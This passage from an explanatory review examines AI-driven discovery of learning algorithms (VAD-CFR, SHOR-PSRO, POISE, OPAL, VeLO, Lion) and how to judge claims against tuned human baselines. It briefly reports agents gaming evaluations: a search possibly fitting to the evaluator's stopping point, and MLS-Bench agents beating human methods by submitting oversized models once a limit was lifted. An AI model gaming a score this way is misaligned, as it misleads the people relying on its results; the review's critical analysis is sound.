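Here π is the set of all players' policies, uᵢ is player i's average payoff, and π₋ᵢ is the set of everyone's policies except player i's. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for one point a game, and each chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Either player could win an average of 0.25 points per game by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both choose all three moves equally often, the exploitability is zero and they are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

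The first family was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). At every decision point, CFR tracks each action's regret, which is a running total of how much more the player would have won by taking that action than by following the current policy. The next policy favours actions with large positive regrets. After many iterations, CFR returns an average of all the policies it has used. People have refined this scheme by trial and error. One well-known version, discounted CFR, shrinks old regrets on a fixed schedule so that early mistakes matter less.

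AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the program accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy, and averages the policies. Each prompt included one of four instructions, chosen at random, such as combining the strengths of earlier programs or trying something unconventional. One prompt in five also included a request for simpler code.

The search produced VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR), in which the shrinkage depends on how large recent regrets have been. At the hundredth iteration, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value when regrets are close to zero and 99.0% when they are most volatile. A negative total keeps only 39% and 6% respectively, so an action that once looked bad can soon be played again. VAD-CFR also increases new positive regrets by 10% and bases each policy on a forecast of the regrets.

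Standard versions of CFR average policies from the first iteration. The oddest change in VAD-CFR is that it leaves out every policy before iteration 500, so a run stopped at iteration 400 would have no average policy to use. The evaluator stopped each run at iteration 1,000. The language model's prompt didn't contain that number, but the search kept the programs that scored best at that point, so the 500-iteration threshold may be partly fitted to the evaluator.

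The second family, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a collection of policies for each player. In every round, a component called the meta-solver sets how often to play each existing policy, and the algorithm adds a new policy that is the best reply to that mixture. The search began with a meta-solver that plays all policies equally often. It ended with SHOR-PSRO (smoothed hybrid optimistic regret), which blends a regret-based mixture with one that favours whichever policy currently earns the most. The latter makes up 30% of the blend at first and 5% from round 75 onward. SHOR-PSRO also has a fading bonus for rarely used policies, and a second meta-solver that it uses only to measure exploitability.

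VAD-CFR and SHOR-PSRO both converged faster than the human-designed algorithms on the design games, which included small versions of poker and Liar's Dice. The held-out games were mostly larger variants of the design games. In three-player Leduc poker, VAD-CFR reduced exploitability below 0.001, while most of the human-designed algorithms levelled off at higher values. In six-sided Liar's Dice, it only matched discounted CFR. Across 11 games in total, VAD-CFR matched or beat the best earlier result in 10, and SHOR-PSRO did so in 8.

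Larger versions of the same games are a fairly easy test of whether an algorithm generalises. The researchers also tested SHOR-PSRO on thousands of random payoff tables for three to five players, unrelated to poker or dice, and it reached lower exploitability than every established meta-solver they compared. This result is better evidence that the search found an algorithm that generalises.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of SHOR-PSRO and measured the effect. In the table, zero means the altered version performed as well as the full algorithm, and higher is better.

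| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Design games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the regret-based mixture | −2.292 | −1.268 |
| Use the measuring meta-solver in training too | −0.584 | −0.541 |
| Remove the pull towards the best policy | −0.069 | +0.020 |
| Freeze the schedules | −0.104 | +0.016 |
| Remove the bonus for rarely used policies | −0.015 | +0.012 |
| Replace everything with a minimal version | −0.038 | +0.059 |

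The regret-based mixture was essential in all the games. The pull, the schedules and the bonus helped slightly on the design games and hurt slightly on the held-out ones. These differences are small, but we would expect them if the search had added parts that raised the design score without making the algorithm better in general. The minimal version, PM-PSRO, adds up how far each policy's payoff is above or below average and plays the policies with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The researchers also simplified VAD-CFR, giving it fixed discounts but keeping its late start to averaging. Both simplified algorithms generalised better than the originals.

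### Three other searches

Later systems used similar loops but gave the language model different things to write. Sygkounas and colleagues banned the standard mechanisms of RL to see whether the model could find others. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, which looks for better ways to train language models by RL. Li and colleagues' system designs tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead before they move. Tree search doesn't change a model's parameters, so it isn't strictly a learning algorithm, but designing it is much the same task.

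| System | What the language model writes | Design tasks | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with banned mechanisms | The loss and training logic of an RL agent | 5 control tasks | 24 per island in each of 10 generations |
| POISE | How training scores a language model's answers and updates the model | 6 sets of mathematics problems | 64, including the human original |
| Game-playing search | Five parts of a tree search, plus advice for each game | 50 games | As many as the compute budget allowed, in five separate searches |

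Sygkounas and colleagues did not allow candidates to use bootstrapped value estimates, which emerged in both LPG and DiscoRL, or actor-critic methods, in which an agent learns a policy and a value estimate side by side. Each candidate went through 25 full training runs, five on each task. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a search of ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours. The choice of language model made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, searches with GPT-5.2 ended with scores between 0.65 and 0.69, and those with Claude 4.5 Opus between 0.37 and 0.47.

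The two best rules both learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them, CG-FPD, then trains the policy to imitate the plans. Sygkounas and colleagues tested both rules against four standard algorithms on the five design tasks and five new ones. The better evolved rule had the highest average score on three of the ten tasks, tied for first on two, and trailed the best standard algorithm on five. Among the new tasks, CG-FPD scored 248 on Swimmer, where the best standard algorithm scored 95. It scored 1,604 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, where SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, scored 4,595.

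Even these mixed results somewhat overstate how well the evolved rules perform. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' internal settings separately for each environment, including the new ones. They also scored each training run by the best agent it produced at any point, so a rule could score well even if its agents later forgot what they had learned. Performance often rose and fell during training, and gains did not always last to the end. When the researchers added one of the banned value estimates to CG-FPD, peak scores fell on all three tasks they tried, but results varied less from run to run, which the design score did not reward.

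POISE began from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used way of training language models to reason. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, here eight, and each answer i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a single correct answer among the eight has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct answer more when correct answers are rare.

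Gemini 3 Pro proposed and wrote 63 variants of GRPO. Xia and colleagues used each to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 problems. The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. The share of AIME25 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%.

AIME25 has 30 problems, so the rise means 13 solved instead of 8. Those five problems account for more than two thirds of the overall gain. Xia and colleagues describe the benchmarks as held out because the model did not train on them, but the overall score on those benchmarks guided the search for the algorithm. These figures therefore can't show how much of the gain would carry over to fresh problems.

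One of the two ideas combined in VM-AV-GRPO, validity masking, stops training from reinforcing wrong answers just because they are well formatted. Suppose a group contains four badly formatted answers, which score −1 each, and four well-formatted wrong answers, which score 0 each. Without masking, the mean is −0.5, so the wrong answers are above average and training makes them more likely. Validity masking leaves the badly formatted answers out of the statistics, so the mean is 0 and training no longer favours the wrong answers.

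The other idea, "analytic-variance scaling", divides by the square root of (mean of r² − square of the mean of r), which is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. It was a change from BN-GRPO, an ancestor in the search that scaled rewards over a whole batch. The variant that introduced it differs from GRPO mainly in a minimum value for the divisor, a stricter penalty for bad formatting and a weaker push towards varied answers. Its gain of 3.1 points must come from those changes or from chance. Xia and colleagues caution that the gain reflects several changes made together.

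POISE also offers some evidence on how to choose parents. It kept three at a time, and in 11 of 21 comparable rounds the parent with the strongest later descendant was not the highest-scoring one. BN-GRPO scored 44.2, well below the original GRPO, but VM-AV-GRPO descends from it. A search that built only on its current best program would have discarded BN-GRPO. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on POISE's discoveries is narrow, since it covers mathematics and few model settings, and that every candidate needs a full training run.

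The game-playing search had the most thorough tests of the three. Li and colleagues compared the methods it evolved with 15 established tree-search methods, giving every method 50 milliseconds per move. The reference method was PUCT, which AlphaZero uses. The table shows how often the evolved methods ranked above PUCT, averaged over the five searches.

| Test games | Share ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|
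| 50 design games | 65% |
| 19 held-out games made by people | 62% |
| 360 synthesised games | 70% |
| 17 games, with neural networks giving advice | 53% |

The evolved search kept almost all of its advantage in new games. It largely lost that advantage when neural networks evaluated the positions, scoring 53%, which is too close to half to count as a lead. It did badly against specialist programs, evidently because better search can't make up for poor knowledge of the game. Against their entry-level settings it scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, and it lost nearly every game at higher settings.

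Li and colleagues also measured exploitability, which their design process did not optimise. The evolved search procedure lowered it in all three games they checked. But the design process also produced code that estimates an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions, and adding that code raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent who knows how the code makes its estimates can mislead it. The design score came from games against particular opponents, so it did not fully capture this weakness.

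### Agents that run their own experiments

In these systems, a fixed program picks the parents and runs the tests. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent does more of the work. Autoresearch has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. In the third, a person writes instructions in plain English.

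The agent edits the second file and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. At this pace, it can try roughly a hundred changes overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. A lower score is better, and measuring per byte allows fair comparisons between models that split text into different units.

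Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, report that an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte on this task, beating the lowest published figure. The result shows that an agent can improve on earlier tuning efforts on a fixed problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the winning training program would be best for a larger model or a longer run.

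In 75 experiments, the team of agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) kept seven improvements. Some fitted more training steps into the five minutes, some gave the model more parameters for each unit of text, and some improved the optimiser. The extra steps are useful to anyone with the same hardware and time limit, but a different GPU may require different choices. The original task is set up for an H100, and *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) had to adapt it for a smaller card. In that study, a single agent made moderate progress early and soon levelled off, while teams of agents started more slowly.

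Later groups have put far more computing power into the same five-minute problem. *GitSwarm* (2026) describes 20 agents running GPT-6 Astra on 16 GPUs for almost 67 hours. The agents tested changes to the model's shape, attention mechanism and optimiser, among other things, and published the ideas that failed as well as those that worked. Running more experiments on one small problem also raises the chance of a lucky result or a recipe that suits only that problem.

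In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe OPAL (optimizer with an agent in the loop), in which an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites the optimiser's code during a single training run. The agent monitors the loss and other signals, and can give each group of parameters its own update rule. It can respond at once if the loss suddenly jumps, whereas an ordinary optimiser can only follow rules written in advance. OPAL keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it can't tune a recipe to one benchmark over many runs.

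Bai and colleagues tested OPAL in settings for which nobody had tuned a recipe. They took a 162-million-parameter language model, for which an online leaderboard has many finely tuned recipes, and either trained it on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz or cut the batch size to a quarter. OPAL matched or beat the best of five leaderboard recipes in every case. The Chinese and Thai figures are averages of three runs. In the three language tests, the results for OPAL and one leaderboard recipe are based on an average of the model's weights over the last updates, while those for the other four recipes are based on the final weights alone. Some of OPAL's lead over those four may therefore come from the averaging.

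OPAL also improved on official recipes elsewhere. For the image generator LightningDiT-XL/1, it lowered FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83.

A test on Amharic text shows how much depends on the baseline. Scores are in bits per sentence, and lower is better:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
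| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the tuned recipe | 80.73 |

Trying several learning rates, one of the oldest methods in the field, gained slightly more than the agent did. When the agent started from the tuned recipe, it still improved on it, but only by 0.16. The learning-rate sweep needed several training runs and OPAL needed one, so OPAL looks most useful to someone who can do only one serious run.

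OPAL partly answers the worry that automated research overfits a single setting, because it did well in several languages and on two kinds of model without practising on them. But it doesn't produce a finished algorithm that others could freeze and test on new tasks. Each new run needs the agent again, and success in one run doesn't guarantee success in the next.

### Code search and meta-gradients compared

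Code is much easier to inspect than the weights of DiscoRL's network. The AlphaEvolve researchers could name and remove individual parts of SHOR-PSRO, which left them with a shorter algorithm that generalised better. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that POISE's analytic variance is a familiar standard deviation, although the system presented it as a new mechanism. So the code is worth reading even when a language model has explained it. However, when Li and colleagues removed the parts of their best tree search one at a time, they found that no part helped on every group of games, which suggests that the parts work together in ways that a reader cannot see from the code alone.

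Compute use is harder to compare, because the searches used different hardware and had different aims. The search with banned mechanisms used 1,200 GPU-hours, about twice what GREMLIN needed to learn a rule by meta-gradients but far less than DeepMind used for Disco57. The methods also get different amounts of information from each trial. A meta-gradient indicates how to change every weight in the rule, but it takes so much compute that DiscoRL is limited to a short window of updates. A code search gets little more than a score for each candidate, but it can score a complete training run on anything that a program can measure. Scoring complete runs can avoid short-horizon bias, though autoresearch brings the problem back with its five-minute limit.

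Code search can also, in principle, explore a wider range of algorithms. Sygkounas and colleagues note that no smooth path of small adjustments connects one program structure to another, so a language model can make changes that gradient-based search can't. When they banned value estimates, the model wrote rules that used planning instead. They concede that the discovered rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update, which they attribute partly to the search space and partly to the limits of the language model.

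## What would show that a machine-designed algorithm beats human ones?

Disco57 beat published rules on the games that its search had used, and SHOR-PSRO beat established meta-solvers on payoff tables that its search had never seen. Both results count as a machine beating human designers, but they support different claims, and neither tells us whether the new algorithm was worth the compute it took to find. Reports often run four claims together:

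| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better on the design tasks | New runs of the finished algorithm and of a tuned baseline on those tasks |
| Better on held-out tasks | The same comparison on tasks that played no part in the search or in choosing the winner |
| Better at larger scale | The same comparison at several model sizes and training lengths, with the baseline tuned again at each |
| Better per unit of total cost | A full account of what each method costs to discover, tune and run |

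An algorithm can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as the step size of 0.3 did in the first worked example.

A machine-designed algorithm saves compute overall only if it is used enough times to make up for the compute used to discover it. If discovery takes D GPU-hours, and each later use takes C_old with the human method and C_new with the new one, the break-even point is D / (C_old − C_new) uses. For example, a search that took 1,000 GPU-hours and cuts 10% from a 100-GPU-hour training run breaks even after 100 such runs. The compute for each use should include tuning, so a method that works at its default settings can save compute even if a single run is no faster.

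Comparisons should also account for running time or money, because a step can take longer with one optimiser than with another. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with Muon and SOAP, two human designs that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW did over the same number of steps. But a pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so their lead was much smaller when each optimiser ran for the same time.

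### How chance picks a winner

Suppose a designer writes 64 learning algorithms, none better than the baseline, and tests each with one training run. The score depends partly on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data, so it varies around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About two thirds of the scores fall within half a point of the true value, but the designer reports only the best one.

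On average, the highest of several independent draws from a normal distribution is above the mean, and the gap grows with the number of draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the gap as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 64 draws it is about 2.34. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the 64 algorithms will therefore look about 2.34 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 points better than the baseline, even though none of them is better.

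Averaging several runs of each candidate divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs:

| Runs per candidate | Total runs | Noise in each average | Apparent lead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.29 |

A fresh test, which retrains only the winning candidate with new seeds, takes much less compute. The luck that helped the winner get selected doesn't carry over to the new runs, so if it is no better than the baseline, its average lead in them is zero, however many candidates it beat. The new runs are noisy too, so the test also needs repeats. With ten new runs each of the winner and the baseline, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.22 points, so chance would hardly ever produce a lead of 1.2.

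Retesting the winning algorithm with new random seeds only removes luck due to the seeds. If the score is based on 30 exam questions, the algorithm may have won because it happens to suit those questions, so the test needs new questions too.

Searches can still find real improvements despite the selection effect, because candidates usually do differ in quality. Suppose their true quality also varies around the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the best of 64 looks 1.66 points better than the baseline. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of that lead is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread in true quality and e is the noise. Here s and e are equal, so half the lead is real, and a fresh test would show the winner to be about 0.83 points better.

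Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of test items. When the set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on items outside the set. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A loop that edits training code instead of prompts and keeps whatever scores better works the same way.

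A search for intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses that help an RL agent learn, comes closer to algorithm design. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared two searches of 120 candidates each. One used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses earlier results to choose new candidates, and the other drew candidates at random. The study tested each candidate on two tasks with three seeds per task, then retested the top three from each search with ten fresh seeds per task. CMA-ES had the better search score, 0.707 against 0.610. On the fresh seeds, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, the best to 0.596, while those of all three random-search finalists rose, the best to 0.632. Selection luck explains why the CMA-ES finalists fell, but not why the others rose. The rise may have occurred because different batches of candidates had used different seeds during the search,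 some harder than others.

### Untuned baselines

Running more seeds doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline, which biases every comparison in the same direction. Optimisers for language models are the best-studied case. Developers have often claimed that a new one trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned only the learning rate in a recipe that many of these studies used as the baseline. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have trained twice as fast as the published baseline.

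Wen and colleagues then compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, until nothing helped. They repeated this at several model sizes and training lengths, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest model. They defined speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needs. The best speedup was 1.4 for the smallest models and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

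Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, which sets how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping the runs early could have given the wrong ranking, because rankings sometimes flipped as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Ten of the eleven optimisers were designed by humans, so inflated claims are a problem for the whole field, not just for machine discovery.

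Whether the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow is less clear. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model with a fairly short training run. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found Muon and SOAP consistently ahead in much longer runs, which trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a variant called MuonH kept a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the length of training. MuonH also beat AdamW on an 8-billion-parameter model, although both used hand-picked settings. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) attributes most of the gain from one modification of Muon to a gap in tuning, but also finds a small real advantage that grows with model size.

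Results vary by task as well. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared optimizers on four tasks using diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Nothing beat a well-tuned AdamW on two of the tasks, gains were tiny on a third, and Muon had a clear lead on the fourth. These models had at most 137 million parameters. A claim about large models needs tests on large models, because results from small ones can overstate or understate an algorithm's advantage at larger scale.

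### VeLO

VeLO is a learned optimiser like that of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but trained on far more tasks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months to train it because they wanted an optimiser that would work on almost any problem without tuning. They noted that an optimiser trained for a single task does extremely well on it but takes too much compute to train for most applications. Training VeLO made sense only if many people would use it. If it saved half the compute of a training run that normally takes one TPU-month, it would need 8,000 such runs to save as much compute as its training used.

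In the first tests, on 83 small tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO on about half of the tasks. On more than 85% of them, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. These are strong baselines, but the test tasks resembled the tasks used to design VeLO.

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO did less well on tasks less like those it was trained on. Its performance fell on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. It did worse than an untuned human-designed optimiser on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and worse than Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

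In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) re-tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark. They compared it with five human-designed optimisers at default settings and measured the time each took to reach a target. A score of 1 means an optimiser was fastest on every task.

| Optimiser | Target on training data | Target on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
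| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

VeLO was slow to lower the training loss, which is what its designers had trained it to do. Its lead on unseen data counts in its favour, though Rezk and colleagues suspect that the lead came partly from fitting the training data less thoroughly, which can prevent overfitting. When they counted steps instead of time, Adam led on unseen data too, by 0.50 to 0.39.

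Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO needs tuning after all, because a user has to tell it how many steps the run will last. When they gave it only 75% of the available steps, VeLO reached the training target on one task where it had otherwise failed, but missed the target on another where it had otherwise succeeded. Four tasks are too few to show how good VeLO is in general, but the re-test removes much of the justification for using 4,000 TPU-months on it.

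Later learned optimisers took far less compute to train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours, using small networks that classify 8×8-pixel images. It beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The 4.5 GPU-hours exclude the research behind the optimiser, and people supplied much of its design. The user still has to set the learning rate, and Celo2 borrows a step from Muon that makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction.

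Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by giving it more practice on the later parts of long runs, where learned optimisers tend to fail. The optimiser first imitates Muon and then learns to do better. This took less than 7 GPU-hours. The result beat well-tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. This is good evidence for the claim about held-out tasks, because the design tasks contained no language. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, however, Muon had the lowest loss.

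### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found the optimiser Lion through an evolutionary search over programs, which started from AdamW and used about 3,000 TPU-days. To check that the search itself was useful, they gave four times as much compute to tuning AdamW's constants and to testing random programs. The evolutionary search still did better than either.

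The design tasks took less than 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 searches, candidates began to do worse on larger tasks early in the search, even though their design scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger and passed only those that beat the baseline on to one 100 times larger. Then they simplified the winner by hand, removing several functions that made no difference. The core of the final rule is:

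update = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion improved accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points and cut compute by up to a factor of five on a larger image collection. Google used Lion in its search advertising system. But Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, when they trained language models on a very large dataset, and they expected no advantage with small batches.

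The re-tests agree with the more modest results. In the tuned comparison by Wen and colleagues, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as models grew. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, training with Lion broke down in two of three runs on one task. Neither comparison repeats the large image experiments where Lion did best. On language models, Lion is about as fast as AdamW and uses less memory. That is useful and could count as an improvement in memory use, but Lion is not the faster general-purpose optimiser that the early results suggested.

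### Other explanations for a better score

A search that is allowed to edit the whole training program can raise the score without improving the learning algorithm, as AutoScientists did by adding parameters and training steps. Such changes improve the training recipe, but they don't show that the model learns more from each step. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem in contests that let people change the optimiser and the architecture together.

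AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, fixes the model and the hardware and measures the time to reach a target. Its creators wanted to end what *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) calls a "cycle of hype and abandonment". Ten teams sent 18 entries to the first competition, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). A human-designed method based on Schedule-Free AdamW won the track that allows no tuning for individual tasks. On diffusion models, however, Schedule-Free came last on every task, so even a win under strict rules may not carry over to other kinds of training.

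Short-horizon bias is another possible explanation. The winning program in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reacts to recent gradients more strongly than Adam does. That may suit the 500-step runs used in the search, but it has not yet been tested on longer runs. The program also uses the sign of the update, much as Lion does. An evolutionary search has no access to the literature, so this search and the one that found Lion may well have arrived at the same idea independently, although people chose the building blocks.

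If a language model had written the same program, it might have recalled Lion from its training data. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an AI agent modified Muon and improved on it by about 5% on a 124-million-parameter model, but the researchers say they would need a deeper search of earlier work to establish what is new. Recall weakens the claim that the machine invented something people had not, although it doesn't make the algorithm less useful.

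Human choices limited the search for Lion, as they did for DiscoRL. The search started from AdamW and lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimisers, so it was likely to produce something similar to AdamW. The search procedure may also contribute little to a good result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method that samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. If this does as well as an elaborate evolutionary system, most of that system's performance comes from the language model and the evaluator.

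### Better than which humans?

The easiest baseline to beat is the best published result for a human-designed algorithm. That result may come from different hardware, a different budget or poor tuning, and the algorithm's designers probably never worked on the tasks in question. A published algorithm that the researchers tune for those tasks is a fairer baseline, and it is the right one for anyone choosing an algorithm today.

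Neither comparison shows that an AI system is the better designer, because that would require giving a human team the same tasks, evaluator, time and compute. The AI system may have tested candidates in thousands of runs on the same tasks that decide the result, which AdamW's designers had never seen. None of the optimiser studies above includes such a human team. The closest is a test of VeLO on image models, which compared it with an Adam recipe that people had refined for more than a year. VeLO matched or beat the recipe on the smaller models and fell behind on the larger ones.

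People can also use knowledge that the search lacks. Metoyer tested rewards on a held-out task in which an agent must find a key and open a locked door. Agents trained with the reward chosen by CMA-ES did better than those trained with no bonus, a standard novelty bonus, or the reward from random search, but they solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents trained with an older hand-designed reward, which gave a bonus for picking up the key and opening the door, solved it in all 20. The searched reward did better on one of the design tasks, where the older reward had no such events to reward. Someone who just wants a trained agent should use the human knowledge, but a study of design skill should give people and the search the same information.

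Newer benchmarks include some of these distinctions. *DiscoGen* (Goldie and colleagues, 2026), which generates discovery tasks, reports design results separately from held-out results. *MLS-Bench* (2026) requires an improvement to hold in other settings and at other scales.

### A checklist for new claims

1. Which tasks guided the search, and which ones decided the winner? Only tasks outside both groups are held out.
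2. How many candidates did the search score, and did the winner get new runs with fresh seeds and fresh test items?
3. How large is the lead in those new runs compared with its standard error?
4. Did the baseline get the same number of tuning trials? *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) asks researchers to state the values they tried, the trials per optimiser and how they chose the final settings.
5. Do the model, data and training length match, and do the scores come from the end of training?
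6. Does the lead shrink, hold or grow over several model sizes and training lengths?
7. What would random search, or plain tuning of the starting program, have found with the same compute?
8. Which parts did people supply, such as the starting program, the building blocks or the final simplification?
9. Does a published method already do the same thing under another name?
10. How many uses would repay the cost of discovery, counting running time and tuning?
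11. Is the human opponent a published figure, a tuned method, or a team with equal time and compute?

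## Do AI agents beat human methods on controlled tests?

Most of the results above for designers that write code come from the teams that built those designers. Three benchmarks from 2026 give many AI agents the same tasks, lock the code that measures the result, and run human-designed methods under the same conditions. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoBench, *MLS-Bench* appeared in May, and Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced *AI4AI-Bench* in August. On DiscoBench and *MLS-Bench*, even the best agent trailed the human methods overall. On *AI4AI-Bench*, the average agent did better than the code it started from, but that code is easier to beat than the human methods on the other two benchmarks.

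| | DiscoBench | MLS-Bench | AI4AI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may edit | Selected parts of a training program | One component | Anything except the evaluation |
| Human opponent | A standard implementation | The best of at least three strong methods | The algorithm already in the code |
| Where the result counts | Datasets the agent never saw | Several settings | The same task, with a hidden final measurement |
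| Limits on the agent | A fixed number of actions | 20 actions, including 3 tests | 4 hours on one GPU |

### How the tests isolate the algorithm

DiscoBench is a fixed set of tasks from the generator DiscoGen. For each task, a short configuration file specifies the field, the modules the agent may edit, the datasets for the search and for the final test, and whether the editable files start empty or with working code.

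In one example, the agent has to write the loss function and network architecture of an RL program, starting from empty templates. The optimiser and the training loop are fixed. The agent can run experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simple video game. After the agent finishes, DiscoGen restores the fixed files in case the agent changed them. It creates the code for the held-out tasks, Pusher and Craftax, only after this step, so the agent cannot find out what they are.

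DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, mostly by recombination. Image classification, for example, has four modules and nine datasets. There are 15 ways to choose which modules are editable, 18,660 ways to divide the datasets, three possible goals and two starting points. Together these make about 1.7 million tasks. Multi-agent RL accounts for 98% of all DiscoGen tasks.

*MLS-Bench* has 140 hand-built tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In one task, the agent designs an optimiser for training a language model, and the baselines are Lion, Muon and a version of AdamW. In another, it changes how RL training computes the advantages of a language model's answers, and the baselines include GRPO. Other tasks, such as writing faster attention code, don't involve a learning algorithm.

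The agent sees the full code of the human methods. It can edit only the component being tested, not the settings that all methods share, such as the batch size. To check that the editable region was wide enough for the human methods, the researchers rewrote each one inside it and confirmed that it reached its published performance. A size limit rejects models with too many parameters. When the researchers lifted this limit on four tasks, some agents beat the best human method simply by submitting a bigger model.

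To combine tasks with different measures, *MLS-Bench* gives the worst human method 0 and the best one 50. If the measure has an upper limit, the score of a result x is:

score = 100 × ((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

where γ is chosen so that the best human method gets exactly 50. Suppose the human methods for a task range from 70% to 90% accuracy and the limit is 100%. Then γ is 1.71, and a new method with 92% accuracy scores 59. A task's score is the geometric mean over its settings, so a method that scores 80, 80 and 10 gets 40, where an ordinary average would give 57. The best human method on a task can also get less than 50, because different methods may win in different settings.

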